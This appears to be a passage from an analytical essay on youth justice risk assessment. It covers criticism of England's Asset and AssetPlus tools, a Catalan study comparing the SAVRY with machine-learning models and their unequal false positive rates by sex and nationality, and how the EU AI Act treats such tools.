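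Haringey Council set out officials' two main arguments in a presentation. The first was that the Audit Commission, then the watchdog for local public spending, had recommended in 2004 that teams use Asset to decide how much intervention to give as well as what type. The second was that research suggested programmes work better when their intensity matches the risk of reoffending. The second argument has some support from studies, mostly of adults, which found that intensive supervision can make low-risk people more likely to reoffend. That finding is a good reason to leave low-risk youths alone, but a weaker reason to add appointments each time a score crosses a threshold.

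The charity Nacro objected that two young people could get different sentences for the same crime, as Bennett (2008) reported in *YJB policy risks unfair sentences*. The policy did allow this, since two boys who committed a burglary together could have quite different scores if one had left school and lived in a chaotic home. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the extra intervention is help or punishment, and it is partly both for a teenager who can be taken back to court for missing appointments. Paylor, in *The scaled approach to youth justice*, added that risk assessment draws more young people into the justice system without dealing with the underlying social problems.

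Stephen Case and Kevin Haines, criminologists at Swansea University, attacked the research behind the policy in a 2009 book. They argued that a factor linked to offending across a large group may not cause a particular young person to offend, so it may be the wrong thing to treat. They also thought that reducing a complicated life to a few ratings lost most of what mattered, including how the young person understood that life.

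The critics' first point is correct, and a high AUC does not refute it. The best evidence against them is a follow-up of 696 cases in the 2005 report. Among youths serving community sentences, those whose Asset scores fell during supervision had fewer new convictions than those whose scores rose. But an assessor who already knew about a new offence would tend to give a higher second score, and the researchers could not rule this out. The officials' case for matching intensity to risk does not address causes. On the second point, the critics seem too pessimistic about prediction, since crude ratings of complicated lives did separate youths with a 27% chance of a new conviction from those with a 76% chance. Their criticism of planning is better supported, because the 150 intervention plans suggest that staff learned little from the ratings about what to do.

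The government later tested Asset in *Assessing predictive validity*, using a score out of 64 that counted both static and dynamic factors. The data came from the *Juvenile Cohort Study*, which covered 13,975 young people in contact with 30 teams. The test was much larger than the first, but it could not settle the argument over causes either.

### AssetPlus

The board then replaced the tool with AssetPlus. *AssetPlus Rationale* (2014) lists Case and Haines's work among the theoretical debates that shaped it, so the criticism had some effect. AssetPlus keeps a single record for each child. Staff record information, explain why the child offends, and then plan around five outcomes, including repairing harm, not reoffending, and safety and well-being. The old forms are no longer current, and *Asset documents* directs readers to AssetPlus.

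The new framework kept the policy that its critics disliked most. According to the official description, *AssetPlus*, the assessment still produces an "indicative Scaled Approach Intervention Level". The word "indicative" presumably leaves room for judgement, but a busy team may well treat the suggested level as final.

The official evaluations also came after AssetPlus was introduced. *AssetPlus Outcome Evaluation* used statistical matching to compare similar groups of children. This is better than comparing a team with its own past, but it can match children only on recorded characteristics. RAND Europe's *Process evaluation of AssetPlus* involved Kerry Baker, who had helped to develop both AssetPlus and Asset. The research team disclosed this and took steps to manage the conflict of interest.

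AssetPlus remains the national framework in 2026. The government's guidance, *How to assess children in the youth justice system*, tells staff that assessment is a continuing process that should lead to a plan.

England and Wales borrowed a good deal of North American research. Baker and colleagues cite American studies of criminal careers and studies comparing formulas with clinical judgement, and they compare Asset with a Canadian inventory for adults. They do not cite the trouble American agencies had with untested risk scores for juveniles. They concluded independently that Asset needed validation, because its own launch had been rushed.

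### The SAVRY against machine learning in Catalonia

Catalonia's justice department uses the SAVRY, the structured professional judgement tool at issue in T.K.'s Washington, D.C., case. Researchers from the European Commission's research centre and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona tested the tool on real cases in *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019).

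In Catalonia, 4,753 young people finished a juvenile sentence in 2010 for offences committed between the ages of 12 and 17. Staff had completed a SAVRY for 855 of them, generally those who seemed more likely to be violent. By the end of 2015, 321 of the 855 (38%) had reoffended, as measured by new arrests. Staff had made the assessments near the end of the sentences, too late to influence the sentences themselves.

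Tolan and colleagues scored the SAVRY both by the assessor's final rating and by the sum of the 24 risk factors. They then trained seven kinds of machine-learning model on some of the cases and used them to make predictions for others. The two best were a small neural network and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each item.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| SAVRY, sum of risk factors | 0.64 |
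| SAVRY, assessor's final rating | 0.66 |
| Best models, SAVRY information only | 0.66 |
| Best models, personal details and criminal history only | 0.70 |
| Best models, both kinds of information | 0.71 |

Reweighting the SAVRY's items improved the models very little. Most of the improvement came from facts already on file, such as age, sex, nationality, province and past offences, which cost far less than an expert assessment. Asset's four facts about criminal history had done similarly well.

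The comparison is slightly unfair to the SAVRY because its assessors were estimating the risk of violence, while the study counted any new arrest. In reviews of other studies, the SAVRY's AUC was about 0.71, somewhat higher than the Catalan assessors achieved in predicting reoffending.

### Unequal errors by sex and national origin

Tolan and colleagues then compared groups' false positive rates by dividing one group's rate by another's. A ratio of 2 means that non-reoffenders in the first group were twice as likely to be wrongly classified as high risk. The researchers treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable, a range borrowed from American law that has no legal force in Catalonia.

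Among young people who did not reoffend, the machine-learning models wrongly classified foreigners as high-risk almost twice as often as Spaniards. The models also made this mistake much more often with boys than with girls. In a later analysis by the same team, logistic regression using personal details and criminal history made it three or four times as often with boys as with girls.

The SAVRY's sum stayed within the acceptable range for both sex and nationality overall. The assessors' final ratings were also within that range for foreigners as a whole, but they wrongly flagged girls less often than boys. Both the sum and the ratings wrongly flagged young people from the Maghreb, the region of North Africa that includes Morocco, more often than Spaniards. This difference did not show in the overall figure for foreigners because Latin Americans fared better.

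These groups reoffended at different rates.

| Group | Reoffended by the end of 2015 |
|---|---|
| Boys | 40% |
| Girls | 20% |
| Spanish nationals | 32% |
| All foreigners | 46% |
| Latin Americans | 45% |
| Maghrebis | 55% |

A model trained to be accurate learns these differences. Given all the information, and with other things equal, the logistic regression raised a youth's predicted chance of reoffending by about 15 percentage points for being Maghrebi and 14 for being Latin American, and lowered it by 20 for being a girl. This improves predictions on average, but it also pushes many foreigners who will never reoffend over the cut-off because other foreigners did. Researchers in New Zealand had met the same problem in the 1970s, when dividing boys by race and class made their score more accurate.

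The SAVRY avoided most of this because its scores hardly differed by nationality. Foreigners averaged 16.3 points and Spaniards 15.3, on a scale that runs to 48. Spaniards scored higher on items such as anger and attention problems, and foreigners on items such as delinquent friends.

Equal error rates can, however, conflict with making a flag equally accurate for both groups, a problem that Tolan and colleagues' measures of fairness do not show. Suppose the SAVRY flagged 60% of reoffenders and 35% of non-reoffenders in both groups. With the Catalan base rates, 45% of the flagged Spaniards would reoffend, compared with 59% of the flagged foreigners. The same conflict arose with Oregon's form. If a "high risk" label can keep a young person in custody, the models' errors are hard to defend, since a Moroccan boy who would have stayed out of trouble could be held because other Moroccan boys were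 arrested. Tolan and colleagues point out that some of those arrests may also reflect closer policing.

### Attempts to correct the models

Removing nationality from the data does not stop models from wrongly flagging Maghrebis too often. Even the models that used only SAVRY information, which does not include nationality, did this.

In follow-up work, the team tried two corrections. The first added copies of some cases to the training data until both groups had the same base rate. This lowered AUC by only about 0.01 and narrowed the gaps, but some versions overcorrected and produced too many false positives among girls, of whom there were only 108. The second removed information about group membership from the data and lowered AUC by about 0.06, enough to eliminate the models' advantage over the SAVRY. Both corrections worked partly by making more mistakes about Spaniards, which does not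 help foreigners. Balancing foreigners and Spaniards also failed to protect Maghrebis in particular.

All these results rest on small groups. Only about 57 Maghrebi youths in the sample did not reoffend. If their true false positive rate were 45%, a sample that small could easily give anything from 32% to 58%. The error bars in the 2019 paper understate this uncertainty because they show only how much the results varied when the team retrained the models on the same 855 people. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) trained a model on 4,652 cases from the wider Catalan data and found that reliable statements about fairness were "near-impossible" for small groups. The direction of the Catalan findings is believable because the base rates explain it, but the samples are too small to trust the exact ratios.

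Tolan and colleagues drew on the American debate, citing ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS and a Pennsylvania study that found no significant racial difference in SAVRY scores. Their conclusion about accuracy and fairness is based on Catalan data, but it is their own and not the Catalan government's. At the time of the follow-up, they knew of no justice system that used machine learning to predict juvenile reoffending. Researchers remain interested in the idea, and Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui (2026) review such work in *Scoping review on the integration of artificial intelligence and machine learning*.

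### What the EU AI Act requires

To use one of these models now, Catalonia would have to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The act does not apply to public bodies in England and Wales.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and seems to rule out an AI version of the Gluecks' table for six-year-olds. It exempts software that helps a person assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. The act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and does not mention American experience.

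A model that also uses proven offences, and that informs a professional's decision, would probably be lawful but "high-risk". This category covers AI that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending, and the act counts bodies that carry out criminal penalties as law enforcement. The main duties are:

- The developer must test the system before anyone uses it, against measures and thresholds set in advance.
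- The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the place and setting where the system will operate.
- The instructions must state how accurate the system is, and the design must allow people to oversee it and override it.
- A public body must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use.

The second duty comes close to requiring local validation. A developer who had trained a model only on youths in Madrid would have trouble showing that the training data suited Barcelona. But the act sets no minimum AUC, number of cases or gap between risk levels, and leaves the developer to choose suitable thresholds. It also does not require evidence that the tool improves decisions.

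These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, the testing duties are not yet in force at the end of 2026, although the ban is. Public authorities already using a high-risk system have until August 2030.

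Many youth risk tools may fall outside the act. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce outputs such as predictions, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Asset's 12 ratings, the sum of the SAVRY's factors and the American points scales of the 1980s all seem to fall outside this definition, even if a computer does the addition. Revised Score 2 is harder to classify, because its designers used a statistical model to help choose the points and then set them by hand.

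The proposed law in Ontario may leave a similar gap. A Catalan agency could need years to introduce a model with an AUC of 0.71, while the act would let it adopt a paper form as weak as Nebraska's without testing it.
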